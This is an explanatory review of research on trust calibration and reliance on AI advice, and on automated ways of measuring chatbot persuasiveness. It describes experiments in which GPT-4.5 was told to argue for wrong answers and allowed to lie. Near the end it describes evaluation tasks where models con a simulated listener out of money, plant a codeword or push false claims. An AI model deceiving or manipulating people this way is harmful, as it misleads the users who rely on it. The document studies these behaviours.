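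$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final}-\text{initial}}{\text{advice}-\text{initial}}$$

If a driver thinks a tablet works for 4 hours, a chatbot says 12 and the driver settles on 10, the weight of advice is (10 − 4)/(12 − 4) = 0.75. The weight is 0 if the driver ignores the advice and 1 if the driver adopts it completely. It is undefined when the advice matches the initial answer.

Whether 0.75 is too much depends on how accurate both parties are. If their errors are unrelated and neither tends to guess high or low, the weight that makes the final answer most accurate on average (by squared error) is

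$$w^* = \frac{\sigma_d^2}{\sigma_d^2+\sigma_c^2}$$

where σ is the typical size of the driver's error (*d*) or the chatbot's (*c*). A driver who is typically wrong by 4 hours should give a weight of 0.8 to a chatbot that is typically wrong by 2 hours, but only 0.2 to one that is typically wrong by 8.

When the answers are choices, researchers count mistakes. Over-reliance means adopting wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting right advice. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) counts only cases in which the person and the AI disagree at first and one of them is right, because someone who already agreed with the advice may not have relied on it at all. It uses two measures:

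$$\text{relative AI reliance}=\frac{\text{switches to right advice}}{\text{all cases with right advice and a wrong initial answer}}$$

$$\text{relative self-reliance}=\frac{\text{right answers kept}}{\text{all cases with wrong advice and a right initial answer}}$$

Someone who takes all advice scores 1 on the first measure and 0 on the second. Counting how often people agree with the AI would show that this person relies on it heavily, but not whether that reliance was wise.

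Researchers have not agreed on how to define appropriate reliance. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, found 22 studies that measured it with objective data and sorted them into three approaches. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) compares how the three approaches classify the same events. If the person and the AI are both wrong at first and the person ends up right, this is appropriate reliance under one approach, "beneficial under-reliance" under another, and not counted under the third.

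### Advisers that are always, sometimes or never right

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, ran four experiments in which they controlled the adviser's accuracy. Participants answered 30 two-option questions about science, logic, probability and general knowledge, such as whether the water level in a swimming pool rises or falls when someone moves a rock from a canoe into the pool. They got about half right, then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, in chats of up to five minutes, and answered each of those five again.

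OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was the adviser in the first three experiments. The researchers told it which answer to argue for and allowed it to lie. In the first four chats, it was right every time, half the time or never. It agreed with the participant's answer in two of the four, so how often it agreed did not indicate how accurate it was. In the fifth chat, it always disagreed with the participant, and the table shows how many participants switched to its answer.

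| Experiment | Feedback after each chat | Adviser always right before | Right half the time | Never right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: AI, 123 students | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: AI, 128 students | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: AI, students | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3: AI, students | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 4: AI, adults online | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4: human, adults online | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

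The final question in Experiments 1 and 2 was one that participants had felt unsure about. In Experiment 3, it was the one they had answered correctly with the most confidence, which is why the figures are lower. Experiment 3 also assigned feedback at random, so a difference between two groups of students recruited at different times can't explain its results.

When participants saw the right answer after each chat, they followed a good adviser much more than a bad one. Without feedback, the adviser's record made no significant difference. The 10-point lead for the never-right adviser in Experiment 3 could easily be due to chance. With only 97 people in those two groups, a modest advantage for the always-right adviser is also possible, but one as large as the 46 points found with feedback is very unlikely.

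Participants without feedback did notice some false claims. In the first four chats of Experiment 2, which covered questions they felt sure about, the adviser that was always right changed their minds in 83% of disagreements, and the one that was never right did so in 53%. Jones and colleagues suggest that people were confident enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable. By the last chat, where they were unsure of the answer, they followed both advisers about equally.

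Experiment 3 also shows that calibrated trust can lead to a bad decision, even though it helps on average. The adviser's last answer was always wrong and the participant's was always right, so everyone who switched to the adviser's answer was over-relying. With feedback, relative self-reliance was 79% for people whose adviser had never been right before, but only 33% for people whose adviser had just been right four times in a row. The second group had good reason to believe the adviser.

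Some participants in Experiment 3 saw only a line stating the AI adviser's answer, with no conversation. With feedback, 25% followed the answer when the adviser was always right and 6% did when it was never right. Without feedback, 19% and 16% did. Conversation was far more persuasive, but the adviser's record had a broadly similar effect in both formats. People may therefore have learned whether the adviser's answer was a useful clue, as they would with a weather forecast, without forming a relationship with the adviser.

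Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in AI starts high and falls with bad news. In Experiment 4, when the AI disagreed with people in the first chat, before it had any record, it changed their minds 83% of the time. In the last chat, the AI that had always been right changed their minds 90% of the time, which was not a significant rise. However, more of the AI's answers were true in the first chats than in the last, which raised the first figure. An exploratory comparison that balanced true and false answers found a rise from 74% to 90%, so a good record may also increase reliance.

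### The ratings beside the behaviour

After the last chat, participants answered single questions about the adviser on a scale from 1 to 7. The table gives the averages from the first two experiments.

| Question | Adviser always right | Right half the time | Never right |
|---|---|---|---|
| With feedback: would you follow its advice in real life? | 4.1 | 3.9 | 2.5 |
| With feedback: how often was it incorrect? | 3.0 | 4.6 | 5.6 |
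| With feedback: is it likely that it made errors? | 4.3 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| With feedback: is it likely that someone told it to argue for a wrong answer? | 4.2 | 4.9 | 5.9 |
| Without feedback: would you follow its advice in real life? | 4.5 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| Without feedback: how often was it incorrect? | 3.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

With feedback, the ratings tracked accuracy well. People who had the never-right adviser knew it was usually wrong and said they would be unlikely to follow it, yet 61% of them had just followed it on the last question. This is partly because they were nearly guessing on that question. Jones and colleagues estimate that about 40% would have switched by chance, which is significantly lower than 61%.

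Participants rated it almost equally likely that the adviser was mistaken and that it was deliberately misleading them, whatever its record. An adviser guessing between two options would be wrong four times in a row only once in 16 attempts, so four wrong answers out of four should arouse some suspicion. But the questions were tricky, and an honest adviser could have shared the students' misconceptions. Credibility scales have separate items for competence and honesty, but a low honesty score may mean only that the source was often wrong.

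Without feedback, some ratings changed although reliance did not. In Experiment 2, participants recognised that the always-right adviser had made fewer errors than the other two. They did not distinguish the adviser that was right half the time from the one that was never right, which is poor resolution in Lee and See's sense. Their willingness to follow the advice in real life did not differ significantly across advisers.

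Different ratings changed in Experiment 3. Participants without feedback rated the never-right AI as less persuasive and more deceptive than the always-right one, but their estimates of how often it was incorrect did not differ significantly. They were rating all five chats, and in the first four the AI had changed their minds 81% of the time when it argued for a true answer and 48% when it argued for a false one. The persuasiveness rating may therefore be a fair summary of the whole session but a poor guide to the last chat, in which the never-right AI changed at least as many minds as the always-right one.

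Jones and colleagues conclude that ratings were generally more sensitive to the adviser's quality than behaviour was. That is encouraging for questionnaires, but no single question detected the bad adviser in both of the experiments that gave no feedback. For example, a researcher who asked only about errors would have found a difference in Experiment 2 but not in Experiment 3.

In the first three experiments, people who scored one standard deviation higher on a scale of susceptibility to persuasion were about 4 percentage points more likely to adopt the AI's answer. The link came mainly from items about whether they enjoy thinking hard. People's ratings of their own expertise in physics, logic or probability did not predict resistance to the AI's answer, although those who rated themselves as more expert had answered more questions correctly at the start.

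### Human advisers

In Experiment 4, the adviser was either GPT-5 or another participant. Everyone received feedback, and participants were not told which kind of adviser they had. Across all five chats, 83% of people ended up with the AI's answer and 65% with the human's. Compared with a mixed record, a perfect record raised the AI's success in the last chat by 35 percentage points, but the human's by a nonsignificant 6.

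Participants noticed that the always-right human advisers were accurate but gave them less credit for it than they gave the always-right AI. They estimated that the humans had made few errors (2.8 out of 7, compared with 2.4 for the AI), but when rating whether they would follow the advice in real life, they gave the humans 4.3 and the AI 5.4.

A preference for machines is an unlikely cause, because 53% of participants with a human adviser thought it was an AI, and whether they thought so made no significant difference to persuasion. The quality of the advisers' explanations is a more plausible cause. The human advisers were ordinary participants who had to defend whatever answer the researchers assigned. Their typical message was 56 characters long, while the AI's was 237. Even when arguing for a true answer, they made false statements in 35% of chats, compared with about 5% for the AI.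 Someone who learns that an adviser was right, but remembers an explanation that made no sense, may reasonably conclude that the adviser was lucky. A pharmacist advising on antihistamines would not have this problem, so the result may not apply to human experts.

### Trust questionnaires and checking

In *The relationship of trust and dependence*, Patton and Wickens (2024) reviewed research on automation and found that, on average, people who trusted a system more were not much more likely to depend on it. This is compatible with the Experiment 1 results with feedback, where average trust and average reliance both fell as the adviser got worse, because comparing people can give a different answer from comparing sources, as in O'Keefe's analysis of persuasive messages.

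The link also varies between studies of AI. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), an experiment on fact-checking with AI, trust correlated at 0.43 with following the AI's advice and at 0.26 with using its explanations. But the paper reports negative correlations between trust and following the advice within each experimental group. Either the groups differed a great deal or some of the signs are wrong, so the 0.43 figure deserves little weight.

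Following advice is also different from examining it. Park and colleagues showed each of 800 people a picture, a description of a situation and an AI's reasoning about whether the behaviour described was morally acceptable. Some of the reasoning contained a planted contradiction, an invented detail or a missing step. Participants said whether they saw an error, how much they agreed with the verdict and whether they would trust the system to make similar judgements.

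Trust correlated at 0.82 with agreement and at −0.45 with reporting an error. Park and colleagues take this as a sign that trust mostly reflects agreement with the verdict and that trusting people examine the reasoning less. The negative correlation could also reflect well-calibrated trust, since people who notice an error should trust the system less. Average trust fell from 3.23 out of 7 for sound reasoning to 2.22 for reasoning with an invented detail. It fell much less, to 2.86, when a step was missing, but only 39% of people reported that error. Because the ratings responded to the errors people noticed, a researcher could not use them to find the ones people missed.

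Confident wording in the reasoning, such as "definitely" and "without doubt", cut the odds that people reported an error by about 40% compared with neutral wording, but did not change their answers to the trust question. This estimate includes cases where the reasoning was sound and reporting an error was itself a mistake, so confident wording may have made people less willing to object in general rather than worse at finding real errors.

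In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) recorded whether people checked an AI's answers. They gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions with a language model's answers, half of which were wrong. Participants could follow links or search the web before deciding. One group also saw how uncertain the AI was about each step of its reasoning. This group clicked links on 32% of questions, compared with 56% for a group that saw no uncertainty information, and searched the web on 25%, compared with 34%.

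A trust questionnaire at the end did not detect this change. Confidence in the AI's answers also did not differ significantly between the groups, and two analyses of those ratings ranked the groups in opposite orders, so small differences mean little. The reduced checking did no measurable harm. Both groups answered about 65% of the questions correctly, and the group that checked less was no more likely to agree with the AI. Fewer clicks are therefore a sign of less checking but do not prove over-reliance.

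Confidence in individual answers was more informative than overall trust. People who saw no uncertainty information rated their confidence in the AI's right answers at 4.2 out of 5 and in its wrong answers at 2.8. They accepted about 82% of the right answers and about half of the wrong ones. They could look things up, unlike the participants without feedback in the experiments by Jones and colleagues, and this may have given them some of the feedback they needed.

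A stricter test is to plant errors in a chatbot's answers and count how many remain in the user's work. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, had 77 people summarise an article, plan a trip and rank survival equipment with a chatbot that gave them false information. In the trip task, people who left more errors tended to paste long passages without editing them. In the ranking task, some of those who over-relied on the chatbot had doubted an answer, asked the chatbot about it and been convinced by its reply. Follow-up questions to the same chatbot are a weak check on its answers, even though asking them looks careful.

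The researchers had told participants to use the chatbot and warned that not taking the study seriously could reduce their pay, so obedience may explain some of the copying. Participants also filled in the twelve-item trust checklist after each task. Comparing their answers with the errors left in their work would directly test whether the checklist scores are related to over-reliance.

### One measurement for two ideas

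Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, point out that trust calibration and appropriate reliance are different concepts, but researchers measure them in largely the same way, by varying how good a system is and counting how often people follow it. If the same count represents both, the claim that calibrated trust leads to appropriate reliance is true by definition, so no experiment can test it.

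Jones and colleagues mostly avoid this problem because they collected both ratings and decisions, which sometimes diverged. In their summary, though, they write that people learn to "trust" helpful models more, and support this with the percentages who switched answers (67% and 21%). Those percentages measure reliance, but someone who read only the summary might think they came from a questionnaire.

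Benk and Sokol also object that calibration requires a known right answer, a stable standard and a fixed question. They describe a hiker who asks an AI which of two paths is shorter and follows its correct answer, then slips and is hurt in a storm on the path, which has no trees for shelter. The usual measures would count this as appropriate reliance, although the path's length was not what mattered most. Similarly, a chatbot might be right about which antihistamine causes less drowsiness when the driver would be better off taking the train.

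This limits how far the results in this area apply. Two-option questions about canoes and coin flips are well suited to measuring calibration, unlike advice about a career or a marriage. But large decisions often include factual questions that have answers, and relying too much on AI for those can still do harm. Benk and Sokol themselves accept that calibration is useful for well-defined problems.

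### When self-reported trust is usable

*Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of questionnaires about the use of generative AI, recommends the three-item version of the trust checklist for research on trust calibration. It adds that a high or low score alone cannot show that someone has good judgement, which depends on whether their trust changes with evidence about the system and whether their actions suit the risk.

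The recommendation makes sense if researchers know how accurate the system is and users have some way of finding out. Suppose a pharmacist has checked two versions of the chain's chatbot and found one much less accurate about hay fever medicines. If users trust both equally, their trust is poorly calibrated, and the company can learn this from a questionnaire. If they trust the worse version less, the company still has to find out whether they follow its advice less, because many people in Experiment 1 took advice from an adviser they rated as unreliable.

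Questions about a particular answer are better than a general trust score for measuring whether people can tell good advice from bad, because the general score averages over answers that deserve belief and answers that don't. The general score is especially unsuitable for testing a change in tone or layout, which may affect how carefully people check answers without affecting what they think of the system.

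Self-reported trust is most useful for studying the attitude itself, for instance when a company wants to know why people avoid an accurate chatbot. Behaviour in most reliance experiments can't explain this avoidance, because the experiments give everyone the advice whether or not they would have asked for it.

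## Interviews, panel surveys and chat logs from ordinary use

Outside experiments, where researchers usually choose the chatbot and the question, people pick a product they like, ask about something they need to know and may keep using it for months. Researchers can study this ordinary use through interviews, repeated surveys and records of real chats, to find out what people mean by a word like "credible", whether an opinion lasts, and how often anyone questions an answer.

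Interviews, panel surveys and chat logs are weak evidence about causes because they don't randomly assign people to conditions. If people who see ChatGPT as a companion also find it more credible, seeing it as a companion may have made it more credible to them, or they may have grown attached to it because it kept giving them good answers. Panel surveys help to separate such explanations by following the same people over time, but not completely.

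### Whom people have in mind

Jonas, Greussing and Taddicken (2025), in *Disentangling (hybrid) trustworthiness of communicative generative AI as intermediary for science-related information*, interviewed people about whom or what they trust when a chatbot answers a question about science. Interviewees' judgements could extend beyond the chatbot's interface to its technical infrastructure, developers and the organisations behind it. Landerberg, Flatmo and Said (2026), in *Trust as a Situated User State in Social LLM-Based Chatbots*, followed 27 users of My AI, the chatbot inside the messaging app Snapchat, for four weeks. They found that users' trust in My AI depended partly on their privacy concerns and their trust in Snapchat.

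A few dozen interviews can show that people have different sources in mind when they rate credibility, but not how many people think of each source. Researchers could find out by asking survey respondents, straight after a credibility rating, whom they were thinking of.

### What students mean by credible

In *College Students' Credibility Assessments of GenAI-Generated Information for Academic Tasks*, Choi, Bak and colleagues interviewed 25 American students about how they judged the AI answers they used for their studies. The researchers derived nine criteria and grouped them under expertise (correctness, relevance, creativity, concision, proper format and being up to date) and trustworthiness (lack of bias, explained reasoning and human-like language).

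Some of these criteria have little to do with whether an answer is true. One student thought less of ChatGPT's poems because they were full of clichés, and another said that bad grammar and punctuation would affect how credible an answer seemed. A low credibility score from these students might reflect only dull or careless writing.

None of the nine criteria resembles goodwill. Choi, Bak and colleagues suggest that the students did not know enough to judge whether language models or their developers had good intentions. If so, a student asked to rate whether ChatGPT "has my interests at heart" would be making up an opinion. But the researchers started from a definition of credibility that leaves out goodwill, and they asked about coursework, whereas someone who discusses a divorce with a chatbot may well have a view on whether it cares.

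The students also disagreed about bias. One preferred ChatGPT for serious questions because Google returned people's opinions while ChatGPT gave "a nonbiased answer", an example of the positive machine heuristic. Another worried about prejudice in chatbots' training data. Both would understand the word pair biased/unbiased, so their different ratings would reflect a real difference of opinion.

Criteria that people mention in interviews may have little influence on their ratings. One student interviewed thought people trust something more if it seems human, but in *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?* (2025), a survey of university students, human-likeness did not significantly predict trust. The strongest predictors were perceived expertise and risk. The interviews are also old. They took place between April and June 2023, mostly with users of a basic ChatGPT that did not show its sources.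 Of the 25 students interviewed, 17 were studying information science.

### Differences between people and changes within them

In *Tool or social actor?*, Klein and Utz (2026) analysed four waves of a panel survey, in which the same people answer similar questions several times. The first wave included 618 active users of AI, and the fourth included 485. In *Longitudinal Dataset of Psychological Variables Influencing AI Perception and Usage*, Faller, Henestrosa and colleagues describe the full panel, an American sample that completed six surveys at two-month intervals from September 2024.

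In *AI Trends Wave2 Survey*, the Leibniz-Institut für Wissensmedien's second-wave questionnaire, respondents answered questions about their favourite AI system, which could be a chatbot such as ChatGPT or a voice assistant such as Alexa. They chose whether it was more like a tool or a social actor, then rated its credibility on five word pairs, with "believable", "accurate", "trustworthy", "unbiased" and "credible" at the favourable end. Further items measured social presence, here meaning a sense of human contact, warmth and sensitivity in the interaction.

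Klein and Utz found that, within waves, enjoyment and perceived intelligence statistically accounted for a link between whether people saw their AI as a tool or a social actor and how credible they found it. Social presence did so only in the first wave. They found no such link between credibility and whether people mainly typed or spoke to the AI. The result for intelligence is less informative because the intelligence scale includes "competent" and "intelligent", two of the words McCroskey uses to measure credibility.

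Links of this kind can appear in every wave even if nobody's opinion ever changes. Suppose one user always finds ChatGPT warm and credible, and another always finds it cold and not credible. Warmth and credibility are correlated across the two users, but we can't tell from them what happens when a chatbot comes to seem warmer. *Why the Cross-Lagged Panel Model Is Almost Never the Right Choice* discusses the criticism that a common method of analysing panel surveys can give biased results because it ignores lasting differences between people.

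Klein and Utz used a model that separates them out, called a random-intercept cross-lagged panel model. In simplified form, it divides person *i*'s credibility rating at wave *t* into three parts:

$$y_{it} = \mu_t + B_i + w_{it}$$

Here μ is the average rating in that wave, *B* is how far this person usually is above or below average, and *w* is how far the rating differs from the person's own usual level. The model divides social presence ratings in the same way, with *v* as the temporary part, and then estimates

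$$w_{it} = a\,w_{i,t-1} + b\,v_{i,t-1} + e_{it}$$

where *e* is whatever the previous wave does not predict. If *b* is positive, a person who finds ChatGPT warmer than usual in November tends to find it more credible than usual in January. Mediation over time would need a chain of such effects, from seeing the AI as a social actor to social presence and then to credibility. Klein and Utz found no support for mediation within persons, through social presence or anything else. A company therefore can't conclude from the links within waves that making its chatbot seem more social would make each user find it more credible.

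The result does not rule out such an effect either. If a warm conversation makes an AI seem more credible for an afternoon, surveys two months apart will probably miss it. Muthén and Asparouhov, in *Can Cross-Lagged Panel Modeling Be Relied on to Establish Cross-Lagged Effects?*, question whether even the version with separate personal levels can establish effects from one wave to the next, and examine models in which variables affect each other within a wave. The questionnaire may also have missed gradual changes, since people had to choose between "tool" and "social actor". The second survey also asked people to name their favourite AI again, so someone who had switched from Alexa to ChatGPT would appear to have changed their opinion of one system.

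In *From Tools to Companions?*, Luther and Sarigül analyzed all six waves of the panel. They expected more people to see AI as a social actor over time, but the share who did so fell. This fits Heyselaar's suggestion that people respond socially to a technology only while it is new. However, the panel shrank from 1,007 people to 434, according to Ehrhardt's *From Creepiness to Delegation*, so some of the apparent change could come from who left.

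Different kinds of trust can also move in opposite directions, so a single trust score might show no change. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) surveyed users three times. Participants came to see AI as more reliable, but their average rating of how safely it handled data fell from 5.9 to 4.9.

### Claims about checking

Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, surveyed 192 people online, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, about their experience of chatbots' fabrications. Most of the questions were open-ended. Among the 187 who used language models, 38% said they always verified the output, 51% did so selectively and 11% did not.

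Some people who claimed to verify everything also admitted relying uncritically on summaries. They may not think of a summary as something to verify, especially if they supplied the original document, or they may have described what they think they should do. Either way, a question such as "Did you open the original the last time a chatbot summarised something for you?" would make it harder to report an intention instead of what they did.

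Other answers show why a general trust rating can be ambiguous. One participant reported trusting an answer "100%" when a mistake would not matter and 70–80% when it had to be correct. That person's trust depends on the situation, which most trust items don't mention.

Taking Ryser and colleagues' survey seems to have reduced some participants' trust in AI. The survey included an example of a hallucination, and one participant responded that every answer AI had ever given them now made them feel insecure. The 31% who reported a significant loss of trust therefore probably include people who lost it while filling in the questionnaire.

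### Scrutiny in recorded conversations

Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, looked through chat logs for signs that users were checking the chatbot's answers. They collected 489,283 answers, each with the user's next message, from 98,007 conversations. Some came from ShareChat, a collection of publicly shared chats with ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity, and the rest from WildChat, whose users had agreed to have their ChatGPT conversations recorded.

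A language model sorted the user messages into checking, challenging and accepting. Checking meant asking for evidence, the reasons for a claim or confirmation, as in "Are you sure?". Challenging meant disputing the answer or proposing a correction, and accepting meant simply carrying on. The model excluded messages that did not respond to a checkable claim or recommendation. After an answer about antihistamines, for example, "Which study found that?" would be checking, "That one made me sleepy last year" would be challenging, and "How many should I take?" would be accepting.

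Biswas and Lin count both checking and challenging as scrutiny, which made up 28.7% of the 368,644 remaining messages. One person reviewed a sample of the labels and agreed with 89% of those for checking, 92% for challenging and 81% for accepting. Some messages the model labelled as accepting may have been questions or objections, so the true rate of scrutiny could be several points higher or lower. Biswas and Lin did not have a second person label the same messages, so they can't say how consistently people would draw these distinctions.

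This rate can't be compared directly with the 38% of people who told Ryser and colleagues that they always verify, because it counts messages rather than people and excludes any checks made outside the chat. The data also leave out answers that got no reply, so they exclude users who followed a recommendation without responding and users who rejected it and closed the chat.

Biswas and Lin then compared answers with and without certain features, adjusting for topic, length, system and position in the conversation. The 1.83 in the table means the ratio of checking to accepting was 83% higher when the answer contained a refusal.

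| Feature of the answer | Checking, relative to accepting | Challenging, relative to accepting |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses all or part of the request | 1.83 | 2.09 |
| Contains a web address | 1.73 | 1.86 |
| Contains a disclaimer | 1.47 | 1.67 |
| Suggests checking or seeking confirmation | 1.23 | 1.24 |
| Mentions research, experts or another authority | 1.18 | 1.07 |
| Expresses uncertainty | 1.10 | 1.04 |

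The figures for web addresses use a coarser adjustment for the system because few answers contained web addresses. These features may not have prompted the scrutiny. For example, a sceptical user might ask for sources early, get an answer with a link, and then keep asking questions. The user's scepticism would then explain both the link and the later scrutiny.

About 32% of answers invoked an authority, such as research or experts, but only 1.3% included a web address. The first figure is probably too high, since a reviewer judged only about two-thirds of a sample of the detected mentions to be genuine. The records may also omit sources that users saw on screen. Even so, many answers apparently sounded well sourced but gave users no link to check.

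Users scrutinised answers much more in some conversations than in others. In the top tenth of conversations with at least five relevant replies, users questioned or disputed more than 70% of the answers. Like Klein and Utz, Biswas and Lin had difficulty telling whether one sceptical reply led to the next or both were just typical of that conversation. Users who had questioned one answer were 25.5 percentage points more likely to question the next. When the researchers compared replies only within the same conversation, the estimates ranged from about 3 points less likely to 8 points more likely. Most of the repetition therefore came from differences between conversations.

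### Agreement and conflict with the experiments

In the chat logs, features of the answer predicted users' reactions only slightly better than guessing. The opening topic, type of request and position in the conversation predicted them a little better, but still poorly. This pattern resembles the finding of *The Decision to Verify* that people's existing views influenced whether they checked an answer much more than the answer itself did.

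Feedback also seems to matter in ordinary use. Jones and colleagues found that people learned to avoid a bad adviser only when they saw the correct answers. The interviewed students said they were more willing to check facts and code than creative writing, and running code gives the user feedback. In the chat logs, 14.0% of the longer conversations that began with a request for technical help were in the top tenth for scrutiny, compared with 5.2% of those that began with a writing request.

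The results for expressions of uncertainty conflict, but the two studies measured different behaviour. In the experiment on medical questions by Villavicencio and colleagues, people who saw the AI's uncertainty clicked fewer links and searched the web less. In the chat logs, uncertain wording was associated with slightly more checking. A user who asks the chatbot for confirmation may be less likely to look elsewhere, so the same wording could increase requests for confirmation while reducing link clicks and web searches.

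Findings on disclaimers also differed. *AI talking science*, by Greussing, Hendriks and colleagues, reports the German experiment in which a warning about data sources did not affect ratings. In real chats, people checked and challenged answers more often when the chatbot included a disclaimer. Perhaps people can question an answer without thinking less of the chatbot, or chatbots add disclaimers to answers that people would have questioned anyway.

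Several of the interviewed students checked ChatGPT by rephrasing a question to see whether the answer stayed the same. This has the same weakness as the follow-up questions in the experiment with planted errors, since a chatbot that has learned a false claim may repeat it every time. The students usually compared sources by searching Google, but a user who did that and found the answer correct would probably count as accepting in the chat logs.

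## Language models used as judges of persuasiveness

Biswas and Lin had a language model sort hundreds of thousands of chat messages, far more than a few people could have read. Developers also use language models in place of human raters and participants to find out how persuasive a new chatbot is. *LLM Persuasiveness Evaluation*, a review of 30 fully automated methods, gives the usual reasons. Experiments on people are slow and expensive, and models change too quickly for researchers to keep repeating the experiments. Some experiments would also be unethical on people, such as letting a chatbot try to con them out of their savings, but harm nobody when the target is another chatbot.

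### Three kinds of automated score

Suppose the pharmacy chain wants to know how persuasive its chatbot's answer about antihistamines is. It could ask a language model to rate the answer from 1 to 5. It could use a smaller model trained on human comparisons to predict which of two texts people would call more persuasive. Or it could tell a language model to play a driver with hay fever, and ask this simulated listener, both before and after it talks to the chatbot, which tablet it would buy.

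The rating and the trained scorer both imitate human judgements, so at best they estimate perceived message effectiveness (PME). *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a review of research on persuasion by language models, describes the link between PME and actual effectiveness as fairly weak. The same limitation applies to a scorer trained on PME judgements.

Simulating a driver looks more like measuring actual message effectiveness (AME), because it compares an opinion before and after the message. But the opinion comes from a language model playing the driver, so the result estimates AME only if the simulated driver's opinion changes when real drivers' opinions would.

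### Agreement with human ratings

Models can match human ratings about as well as people match one another's, but the agreement is weak in both cases. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), a language model chose the same argument as the human majority 72% of the time, while two people agreed 56% of the time. This comparison overstates the model's advantage, because a majority's choices are less erratic than an individual's and therefore easier to match. The model still did slightly better than the average person, who agreed with the majority 65% of the time even with their own vote counted in it.

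Predicting one person's rating is harder. *Personalized Prediction of Perceived Message Effectiveness Using Large Language Model-Based Digital Twins* (Han, Devkota and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on the ratings that 301 young smokers gave to messages about quitting. Models given only the message and some facts about the smoker predicted 24% to 39% of ratings exactly on a five-point scale, barely better than chance once the researchers allowed for how common each rating was. The best models predicted 45% to 49% when they were also given seven of the smoker's earlier ratings. Some of this gain may come from learning how generously each smoker rates, which doesn't help a planner choose between two messages.

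Agreement between models and humans also depends on the quality being rated. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) compared a model's ratings of conversations with a human rater's. The ratings correlated at 0.91 for calls to action and 0.88 for named sources and numbers, but only 0.61 for building rapport and 0.29 for collaborative framing. The model gave a chatbot lower ratings for collaboration when it moralised, whereas the human tended to consider it collaborative unless it was openly hostile. Goodwill is closer to rapport and collaborative framing than to counting sources, so it may be one of the harder parts of credibility to rate automatically.

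Other automated scores do not try to imitate ratings. *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (2026) used formal rules of debate to decide who won 192 debates on British politics, and separately asked people which side was more persuasive. All nine language model versions ranked above the 13 human debaters when people judged, but the models' rankings fell substantially when the formal rules decided the winner. A developer could therefore call the same models excellent or mediocre persuaders, depending on which score they used.

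### Nine methods and fifteen models

If automated methods all measure persuasiveness, they should broadly agree on which models are persuasive. In *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026) adapted nine published methods to a shared set-up and ran them on the same fifteen models. GPT-4.1 mini played the listener wherever a method needed one, and GPT-4o was the judge. The last column of the table shows how closely each method's ranking followed the models' general capability, as measured by one test of knowledge and reasoning and another of following instructions.

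| What the tested model has to do | What determines its score | Rank correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Argue for a claim on a social or political issue | Listener's change of opinion | 0.90 |
| Justify choosing one debate argument over another | Judge's comparison with a GPT-4 answer | 0.65 |
| Persuade someone to eat less meat | Listener's change of intention | 0.63 |
| Rewrite a text to be more persuasive | Scorer trained on human comparisons | 0.58 |
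| Talk a reluctant listener into a harmless request | Judge's rating | 0.50 |
| Get the listener to say a codeword without noticing | Listener's words and judge's ruling | 0.58 |
| Con the listener out of money | Amount given | −0.04 |
| Convince the listener of a false claim | Listener's answer | −0.57 |
| Defend a wrong answer in a group debate | Other debaters' answers | Not tested |

The first five tasks call for rational persuasion, and the last four call for manipulation. Dementaviciute and colleagues excluded the group debate from most of their analysis because its scores were not reliable enough.

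Seven models ranked first under at least one of the nine methods. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 ranked first under two and last under another. Among the eight reliable methods, the average rank correlation between two methods was 0.25, and the highest was 0.73. Random error explains little of the disagreement, since correcting for it raised the average only to 0.29. The average correlation was 0.35 for the ten smaller models and 0.00 for the five frontier models. Five models are too few for a precise estimate, but safety rules mainly concern models like these.

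### Refusals, capability and the task

The disagreement arises partly because some models refuse some of the tasks. Dementaviciute and colleagues scored a refusal as zero, the same as a failed attempt. When they excluded refusals and empty replies instead, the average correlation rose from 0.25 to 0.34. More than half of the rise came from excluding the codeword games for Claude Fable 5.1, which refused to play any of them.

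These figures miss indirect refusals. In the false-claim task, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol almost never refused outright, but in 64% of its paragraphs it corrected the claim instead of defending it. When it did defend the claim, it convinced the listener 91% of the time, compared with 63% for the median model. If *w* is the share of tasks that a model attempts and *p* is its success rate when it tries, its score is roughly

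$$S = w \times p$$

GPT-5.6 Sol attempted 36% of the tasks and succeeded at 91% of those, so it would score about 0.36 × 0.91 = 0.33. A model that attempted 88% of the tasks, the highest share in the study, and succeeded at the median rate would score 0.55. This second model would score higher, despite being less persuasive, because it was more willing to mislead. The 91% may also be too high if GPT-5.6 Sol mainly defended the claims that were easiest to believe.

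General capability also affects the rankings. When models argued for a social or political claim, their ranking was closer to their ranking on capability tests than to the ranking from any other persuasion method. Once the researchers removed the part of each ranking that capability predicted, the average correlation between methods fell from 0.25 to 0.15. Some pairs of methods showed a larger drop. The correlation between the rankings for arguing a political claim and for reducing meat consumption fell from 0.56 to about zero, so these two methods had agreed because both rankings reflected general capability.

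Agreement between methods seemed to depend more on the type of task than on how it was scored. The five methods for rational persuasion had an average correlation of 0.56 with one another, while the three reliable manipulation methods hardly agreed with each other (0.03) or with the rest (0.06). Methods that used the same kind of scorer agreed slightly less (0.14) than methods that used different kinds (0.28). The difference between task types makes sense if rational tasks mostly measure ability, while manipulation tasks also measure willingness, which varies from one task to the next.

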